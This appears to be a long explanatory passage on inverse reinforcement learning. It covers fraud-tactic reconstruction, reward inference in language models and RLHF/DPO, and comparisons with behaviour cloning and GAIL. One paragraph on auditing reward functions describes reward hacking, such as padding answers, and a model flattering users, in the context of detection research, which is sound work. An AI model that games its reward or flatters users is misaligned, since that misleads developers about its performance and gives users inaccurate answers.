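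Ziebart and colleagues also pointed out that routines are difficult to model because real activities often have a typical length. They gave the example of someone who brushes their teeth for 90 seconds, give or take 15. In a simple Markov model, an activity is equally likely to end at every step, however long it has lasted.

### Reconstructing a fraudster's tactics

Fraudsters' ultimate motive is usually money, but how they get it is an open question. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) used IRL to learn fraudsters' tactics and generate new examples for training fraud detectors. Their data came from Ant International, a payment company, and covered about 1.29 million users and 26.28 million payments.

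The model's state is the history of payments and their outcomes. An action is the next payment, including its amount, card, device and timing. The reward is linear in its features, some of which combine an action with what happened before it, such as switching cards but keeping the same device after a rejection.

Training broadly follows MaxEnt IRL, alternating between updates to the reward and the policy. There are too many possible payments to consider them all, so the policy chooses from 64 candidates at each step. Of these, 48 imitate changes seen in real fraud and 16 are more exploratory. A model based on the company's risk system determines whether each generated payment succeeds.

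The researchers added the generated fraud to the training data of four detectors. They measured the share of all fraud that appeared among the 2 percent of payments each detector ranked riskiest. As a control, they added the same number of repeated real examples. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with adding nothing.

| Detector | Repeated real fraud | Generated fraud |
|---|---|---|
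| Ant's own detector | +1.09 | +1.62 |
| TabFormer, a sequence model | −1.68 | −1.61 |
| GraphSAGE, a network of linked payments | +1.10 | +4.56 |
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | +0.33 | −0.05 |

The generated examples improved this measure for two of the four detectors. On a smaller public dataset, which had little fraud to learn from and no payment outcomes, they lowered it for all four.

The company also ran a 30-day test on part of its live traffic. The share of fraud caught in the riskiest 2 percent rose from 40.7 to 43.9 percent for one detector and from 41.8 to 44.6 percent for another. He and colleagues report that these gains caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses, or about $25 per payment. This is stronger evidence of practical value than most IRL studies offer, but the live test had no control with repeated real fraud, so it cannot show how much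 of the gain came from learning a reward.

The method also may not have reconstructed the fraudsters' strategy very accurately. The researchers compared the generated payments with real fraud on five measures. Behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions without inferring a reward, came closer to real fraud on four. The IRL method was best at reproducing how people changed cards and devices after two consecutive outcomes.

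The reward did help the researchers find a pattern they could test. In one fraudulent sequence, it gave high scores to a run of rapid attempts with several cards for the same amount, followed by more attempts for a smaller amount. They turned this into a rule that requires repeated failures, card changes and a drop of at least 20 percent in the amount. They fixed the rule before counting how many sequences it matched. It matched 35 of 885 fraudulent sequences and 4 of 1,604 legitimate ones, so the pattern was about 16 times as common in fraud.

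This supports using the pattern as a clue, though it covers only 4 percent of the fraud. Used alone, it would also produce many false alarms. If one sequence in a thousand were fraudulent, only about 1.6 percent of the matching sequences would be fraudulent.

### Where did the reward predict something new?

The payment pattern comes closest to a confirmed new prediction, because the researchers derived a rule from one case and then found that it held in many others. But the rule predicts a tactic and gives little information about motives. An analyst might also have noticed the pattern without IRL.

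The worm study has the best evidence about what drives the behaviour, because part of the inferred strategy disappeared in worms without the nerve cells that supply the information for it. The dopamine results are similar but weaker evidence. The labyrinth models predict held-out movements well, but their water and home maps mostly describe goals that the researchers already knew about. The time-use study did not test motives.

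These differences depend more on what researchers can change than on how advanced their models are. Biologists could move the water port and test whether a fitted model predicts how mice behave once they have found it again. They could also let the mice drink before entering, which should lower the weight on water from the start. A payment company could change which attempts it rejects and see whether the learned reward predicts how fraudsters adapt. Doctors cannot withhold treatment to test a theory about their motives, but researchers could give them invented cases that differ in one detail, such as how strong a patient's cough is.

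## How is it used with language models?

Engineers train many language models on a known reward, so researchers can infer a reward from such a model's output and compare it with the real one. They can't do this with a mouse or a doctor, whose true reward is unknown. Researchers also use IRL to train language models on text written by people or by stronger models.

### Writing as a sequence of choices

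A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because choosing a token adds it to the text, so the 2008 and causal versions of MaxEnt IRL are equivalent.

Text is harder to handle than a road map because the state contains every earlier token. Two different texts therefore never lead to the same state, so the backward pass has no shared continuations to reuse. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the partition function has to include about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state hardly narrows the possible reward functions, since the state already contains the last token.

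### The reward behind next-token scores

A language model gives each possible next token a score, known as a logit. At a temperature of 1, it picks each token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. This is the policy of causal MaxEnt IRL, with the scores as soft Q values. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, conclude that every language model is optimal, in this soft sense, for some reward. As in IQ-Learn, rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives that reward:

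r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), where the soft value V is zero once the text ends.

Suppose a model writes two-word greetings. "Good" scores 2 as the first word. After it, "morning" scores 1 and "night" scores 0. The soft value after "Good" is log(e + 1) = 1.31, so the implied reward for "Good" is 2 − 1.31 = 0.69. "Morning" ends the greeting, so its reward equals its score, 1.

Adding 5 to the scores of both "morning" and "night" would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The implied rewards would become −4.31 for "Good" and 6 for "morning", but the total for "Good morning" would still be 1.69. This is reward shaping again, because the offset changes only how the total is divided between the words.

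The result reveals little about a language model's goals, because it holds for any policy that gives every token a nonzero probability. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) points out that the same interpretation applies when each step is a block of several tokens.

### The same formula in preference training

Many developers train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses the exponential form twice. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and engineers fit a reward R to their choices with the Bradley–Terry model:

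P(response 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the MaxEnt formula with only two trajectories to choose from.

The engineers then train the language model to maximise this reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage. For a prompt x and a response y, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

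Relative entropy IRL has the same form, with its baseline policy in place of the reference model. β acts as a temperature. Suppose the reference model answers bluntly 80 percent of the time and politely 20 percent, and the reward for the polite answer is one unit higher. At β = 0.5 the share of polite answers rises to 65 percent, and at β = 0.1 it rises above 99.9 percent.

Z(x) sums over every possible response, and *ShiQ* (2025) calls it intractable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, avoids computing it by rearranging the formula to R = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so log Z cancels, and engineers can fit the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

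DPO also implies a reward for each token. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary and the seniority of the job. The token rewards from a model with 2.8 billion parameters picked out both errors. This is a single example, and the researchers present it as qualitative evidence.

Preference training therefore shares MaxEnt IRL's exponential choice rule, soft values and ambiguity from shaping, but it uses different data. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) notes that IRL learns from expert demonstrations, while preference training learns from feedback. A demonstration is one response chosen over all others, so fitting it requires the partition function and a match between the expert's averages and the model's. A comparison involves only two responses, and the trained model does not have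 to match anyone's average behaviour.

Another difference is that the randomness in MaxEnt IRL is in the expert's actions, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model it is in a judge's decisions. β is a setting that engineers choose rather than an assumption about a person.

### Fine-tuning on example texts

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a set of example texts, which makes it a form of behaviour cloning. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with GAIL and with a version of IQ-Learn that minimises the average of

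−log π(a | s) + λ r(s, a)²

over the example tokens, where r is the implied reward. With λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning. The second term penalises large implied rewards, so in the greeting example it favours 0.69 and 1 over −4.31 and 6. It also links each token's score to the value of the text that can follow.

The experiments used models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, from Google's T5 and PaLM 2 families, on summarising, school mathematics and English-to-German translation. IQ-Learn generally improved task scores slightly and made the outputs more varied. On translation, the best of several values of λ, chosen on separate development data, raised the test score from 32.3 to 34.6 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. GAIL was hard to stabilise, especially with PaLM 2.

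How much IQ-Learn slows training depends on whether the model has to generate new text. Using only the fixed examples, an IQ-Learn update took 4 percent longer than an ordinary one for the smallest T5 model and 31 percent longer for the largest. When the model also generated new text, an update took more than three times as long as an ordinary one. Training on the generated text made the model's outputs more varied but barely improved accuracy.

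New text did make the inferred rewards more informative. The total reward of a generated text had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of summary quality and 0.43 with translation quality, but only 0.17 with whether a mathematics answer was correct. For ordinary fine-tuning, all the correlations were close to zero. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that correctness is harder to learn because it depends only on the final number.

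### Rewards from expert reasoning

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys work of this kind. Much of the recent research concerns reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually train this skill with a program that checks the final answer. No such program exists for essays or poems, but there are many good examples a model can learn from.

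*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) derives the usual MaxEnt gradient for a non-linear reward from the optimal policy under a Kullback–Leibler penalty. One language model both writes answers and acts as a critic. The critic compares an expert's answer with the model's and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. The table shows accuracy on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, for three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5.

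| Parameters | Before training | Fine-tuned on expert answers | Trained with the critic | Trained with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The critic's lead over fine-tuning grew from 5.6 to 15.2 points. Fine-tuning was a weak baseline, however, because it taught the models to answer without reasoning, and the two larger models scored no better after it than before. The critic's lead over the best alternative without a checker grew from 3.6 to 8.2 points. In poetry writing, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the 7-billion-parameter model's poem over the expert's 25.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.9 percent after fine-tuning.

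It is less clear that the gains come from IRL. The critic is given the expert's answer to the same question, which in mathematics may let it simply check the result. When Cai and colleagues had the critic judge answers one at a time, as in their derivation, the smallest model's accuracy was 36.9 percent, about the same as with fine-tuning.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) learned a reward from experts' written reasoning, using an adversarial method and three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the reward scored only the end of each piece of reasoning, the method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it gained 14 to 16 points. On medical and broader academic questions, the results ranged from a gain of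 1.7 points to a loss of 3.9, with most differences within the margin of error.

Scoring every token was riskier. One model trained this way scored 38.4 percent on GSM8K, compared with 70.1 percent after fine-tuning. But the finer scores can help locate mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues planted single errors in correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. In the best case, a reward that scored every fifteenth token located the error to within seven tokens 86 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent by chance. The training data also included expert reasoning with planted errors, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.

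This method also counts the model's own reasoning as good whenever it reaches the same final answer as the expert, which may explain much of the gain in arithmetic.

In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stay closer to MaxEnt IRL. They estimate the partition function from the model's own attempts, as guided cost learning does for robots. They used solutions by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as demonstrations and trained Qwen models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they added the learned reward to an answer checker's reward, giving it 5 to 10 percent of the checker's weight.

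This raised average scores in mathematics and coding by 1.8 to 4.3 points compared with the checker alone. The smallest gain, for the 3-billion-parameter model in mathematics, came mostly from two more correct answers on a 30-problem competition. Training that model took 13.3 hours instead of 9. The method beat fine-tuning by 6.3 to 15.9 points, but fine-tuning did not use the checker and had lowered both models' average scores.

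In one series of experiments, the advantage over fine-tuning therefore persists up to 7 billion parameters and grows with model size. None of these reasoning experiments used a model larger than 8 billion parameters, so they do not test whether the advantage holds at the scale of leading commercial models.

### Recovering the reward a model was trained on

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues tried to recover a known reward. They trained two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, then inferred a reward with a maximum margin method instead of MaxEnt IRL. The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84 and 89 percent accuracy.

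They also used the inferred rewards to retrain the original models. The smaller model's measured probability of toxic output fell from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, compared with 6.7 percent under the true reward. For the larger model, the true reward had lowered it only from 23.7 to 22.2 percent, so there was little effect to reproduce.

The test was easier than a real audit because the method learned from pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, which already gave it the right distinction. Even so, Joselowitz and colleagues found eight reward functions that classified sentences about equally well but differed in how heavily they penalised toxicity. A margin method only requires non-toxic text to score sufficiently higher than toxic text, so it does not determine the exact reward values.

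The exponential formula also determines the difference in reward between two responses. If training made one response 20 times as common as before and another half as common, their rewards must differ by β log 40, or about 3.7β. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use this relationship without needing either model's probabilities. They train a network to pick out the trained model's response from a group in which all the others come from the original model. The partition function cancels, and the network's scores serve as the reward.

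The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. Models trained on them won about half of their comparisons with the models under study. Beigi and colleagues then split the reward into simpler features and looked for those that were unusually active in known cases of reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by padding its answers. The features they found identified reward-hacking outputs with more than 90 percent precision.

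An auditor would need examples of the bad behaviour to use this diagnosis, so it may miss kinds of hacking that nobody has noticed yet. The reconstruction also covers only what training changed. If the original model already flattered its users and training didn't change how often it did so, the inferred reward for flattery is zero.

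## Does it do better than copying the expert's actions?

Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), this requires no knowledge of how the environment works and takes little computation. IRL takes more work, so it is worth using only if it imitates the expert better or produces a reward that is useful in itself.

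### How small errors grow

If a program that copies the expert's actions makes a mistake, this changes which states the program reaches next, and the demonstrations may not show what to do there. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a car copies a driver on a mountain road and makes a mistake in 1 percent of the states that the driver normally visits. In the worst case, the car never recovers, and every step after its first mistake is also wrong. On a trip of 100 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, and the expected number of wrong steps is

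(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 37.2.

If the car could always recover immediately, the expected number of wrong steps would be 1. The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower error rate. If the car makes mistakes in 0.1 percent of states, it takes an average of 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step trip and 18.8 in a 200-step trip, nearly four times as many. The longer trip has more chances for a first mistake and more steps left after it that can go wrong.

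A learner that practises in the environment can find out where its own mistakes lead. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a grid of three rows, where the expert stays in the middle and only the bottom row is bad. Suppose the learner has a 10 percent chance of slipping down a row on its second step and goes straight after that. A learner that only copies the expert goes straight on the first step, and it spends an average of about 10 of its 100 steps in the bottom row. A learner that has practised moves up first, so a slip only takes it back to the middle.

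Another remedy is to keep copying but ask the expert for help. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, an algorithm in which the learner acts and the expert then supplies the right action for each state the learner reached. DAgger outperformed earlier approaches at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. However, it needs an expert who is still available, so it can't be used with only a record of old taxi trips.

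### When copying avoids the problem

The mountain-road calculation keeps the error rate fixed as the trip gets longer, but a longer demonstration also contains more actions to learn from. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the usual form of cloning, which maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions, can use the extra actions to its benefit.

Their argument considers whole trips instead of single steps. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Until the copier first departs from the expert's choices, it has lost nothing, and both have visited the same states. The loss is therefore at most the probability of ever departing, multiplied by the largest possible total reward, R. With n demonstrations and N candidate policies, one of which must be the expert's, the loss is at most

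8R log(2N/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, that is 8.5 percent of R with 95 percent confidence, whatever the length of the trip. If every step carries a reward, R grows in proportion to the length, and so does the loss. The quadratic growth returns if the model learns a separate rule for each step, because N then grows exponentially with length.

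Foster and colleagues tested copying the expert's actions on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. With rewards scaled so that the total did not depend on episode length, longer episodes did not increase the copier's loss.

People are harder to copy than these experts, because there may be no candidate policy that matches them exactly and they do not always act the same way in the same state. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert randomises, keeping the total loss below a fixed amount can require a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the task's length. This result covers every imitation method, including those that practise in the environment, so it applies to MaxEnt IRL even though MaxEnt IRL assumes an expert who randomises.

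Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that cloning is a special case of causal MaxEnt IRL. Suppose the analyst allows any reward of the form log π(a | s), where π is one of the policies that cloning can choose from. The soft value of every state is then log Σ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0, so the best policy for that reward is π itself, and IRL selects the same policy as cloning.

Any advantage MaxEnt IRL has over direct copying in imitating the expert depends on which reward functions the analyst allows. In Pittsburgh, a model that copied drivers by learning a separate probability for each turn would need about 600,000 numbers for every destination, while MaxEnt IRL used 22 weights for the whole city. Estimating 22 weights takes far less data, but they help only if they capture most of what drivers care about.

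### The cost of practice

A learner can easily practise on a road map, but letting it practise on patients is unacceptable. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) presents the first algorithm proven to infer rewards efficiently from recorded data alone. Turning those rewards into good behaviour still requires a model of the environment or somewhere to practise.

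Practice can also take a very long time. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of trials standard IRL needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. Only one of billions of possible action sequences may be useful, and the learner may have to repeat the search whenever the reward changes.

One remedy is to start some practice runs from states in the demonstrations. A learner in a maze can practise the last few turns without first finding them. The practice needed then no longer grows exponentially with the length of the task, but in the worst case the learner's errors again grow with the square of that length. The method therefore mixes these runs with ordinary ones that start at the beginning of the task.

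They tested the mixture on three simulated locomotion tasks and two mazes, with 25 demonstrations for each. On four of the five tasks, it learned good policies significantly faster than standard IRL and outperformed cloning. In the locomotion tasks, however, they sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, because without this noise plain cloning already matches the expert with 25 demonstrations. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

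### GAIL with few demonstrations

The best-known comparison with cloning is in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which tested GAIL on simulated control tasks. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores, where higher is better. For Reacher, a simulated arm that moves to a target, the table gives the best score from three GAIL settings.

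| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −32.4 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −5.0 | −4.1 |

With four demonstrations of Hopper, the one-legged robot, GAIL matched the expert and cloning failed almost completely. With 25, cloning did nearly as well as GAIL. On Reacher, cloning did much better than GAIL with four demonstrations and slightly better with 18.

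The conditions favoured GAIL. Each demonstration contained only about 50 state-action pairs, so cloning had about 200 examples in the smallest Hopper test. GAIL had the same examples plus 25 million steps of practice, or 75 million on Humanoid. Individual scores are also unreliable. For the larger robots, each comes from a single trained policy, and on Walker, a two-legged robot, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but only 1,599 with 25.

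GAIL does not produce a usable reward, so its success is evidence that practising in the environment helps, but not that inferring a reward does. Ho and Ermon also tested a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which assumes a linear reward. It matched the expert on Hopper with four demonstrations, but on Ant it scored −2,053, far below the −70 scored by random actions.

### People are different from programs

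Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which of over 50 design choices affect performance. They used 11 demonstrations per task and kept only every twentieth step, a common practice that makes the tasks harder. Most of the demonstrations came from trained programs, but they also had recordings of people for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand.

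The best design depended on whether the demonstrations came from programs or people. The reward formula from adversarial IRL worked best with programs as experts. With people, GAIL's formula did better, as did smaller discriminators with stronger protection against overfitting. Comparing only the states, not the actions, also helped with the human data but hurt on most tasks with program experts.

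Orsini and colleagues suggest an explanation. The learner may be unable to match people exactly, because people pause to think and could end a recording when they considered the task done, while the learner always had to continue for 200 steps. In theory, the adversarial IRL formula puts no limit on the penalty for doing something the expert never does, whereas GAIL's penalty has a maximum. Two tasks are too few to show which design generally works best with human demonstrations, but they cast doubt on rankings based only on program experts, including those in the table above.

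The study also tested Ho and Ermon's prediction that starting from a cloned policy would greatly speed up GAIL. The gain was very small on most tasks, because the untrained discriminator quickly made the cloned policy worse.

Adversarial training is hard to get right. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned GAIL and related methods in a single setup, and they mainly recommended considering methods without adversarial training. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes later work as refinements and alternatives, partly aimed at making GAIL more stable.

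Direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results. Learned rewards usually beat fine-tuning at mathematical reasoning, though fine-tuning was sometimes a weak baseline. Cloning mostly produced more realistic payment fraud. In robotics, Wantlin and colleagues report that developers typically either copy human demonstrations or write the reward themselves. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that recorded human demonstrations have been enough to solve tasks that competing reinforcement learning methods could not. That favours copying over reinforcement learning, but it doesn't compare copying with IRL.

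### A range of rewards instead of one

Unlike MaxEnt IRL, Bayesian IRL gives each candidate reward a probability, which matters when a wrong guess would be costly.

Suppose the analyst concludes that there is a 70 percent chance that a driver minds a left turn as much as one extra mile, and a 30 percent chance that the driver minds it as much as ten. A new shortcut saves three miles but adds two left turns. Under the first reward, the driver gains the equivalent of one mile, and under the second, the driver loses 17. The expected result is a loss of 4.4 miles. A navigation app that used only the more likely reward would recommend the shortcut, while one that used both would recommend the old road or ask the driver.

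Assigning probabilities to candidate rewards takes a lot of computation. Ten possible values for each of the 22 Pittsburgh weights would give 10²² candidates, each requiring its own planning problem to be solved. Sampling avoids checking them all, but usually still requires planning for many of them. The probabilities also depend on the analyst's starting assumptions, and more demonstrations cannot change the relative probability of a reward and its shaped version.

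Bayesian inference is no longer limited to the small problems that Gleave and Toyer described in 2022. Wantlin and colleagues applied it to larger control tasks by inferring only a goal state. This shows the approach can scale when the candidate rewards are simple, but not that it can handle every reward a neural network could represent. Their agent also draws one goal from the inferred distribution and moves toward it, so it does not act more cautiously when the goal is uncertain.

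### When is a reward worth inferring?

Copying the expert's actions is a sensible first choice when the task and surroundings will stay the same and the demonstrations cover the situations the machine will meet. It is even more attractive if an expert can correct mistakes, or if the machine has no safe place to practise. A low error rate on recorded actions is not enough to show that copying works because, as *Physical AI* points out, the machine may meet states that the demonstrations did not cover. Developers therefore need to test it in use.

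A learned reward is more useful than copied actions when the goal or the surroundings will change. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that used expert demonstrations to learn a cost for placing its feet. Its planner could use that cost on different terrain, where the original footsteps would have been useless. A route planner can use one set of weights for destinations that no recorded driver visited. This works only if the reward captures what matters in the new setting. The almond-pouring robot's learned reward was a poor guide for a new controller even on the same task.

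Behavioural cloning cannot replace an inferred reward when the goal is to explain behaviour, because it predicts what the expert will do without separating preferences from circumstances. An inferred reward separates the two, but the analyst still has to check it. With data from two cities, for example, they could fit both a reward and a cloned policy to road features in one city and compare their predictions in the other. If the cloned policy predicts just as well there, there is not yet evidence that the reward captures anything more than habit.
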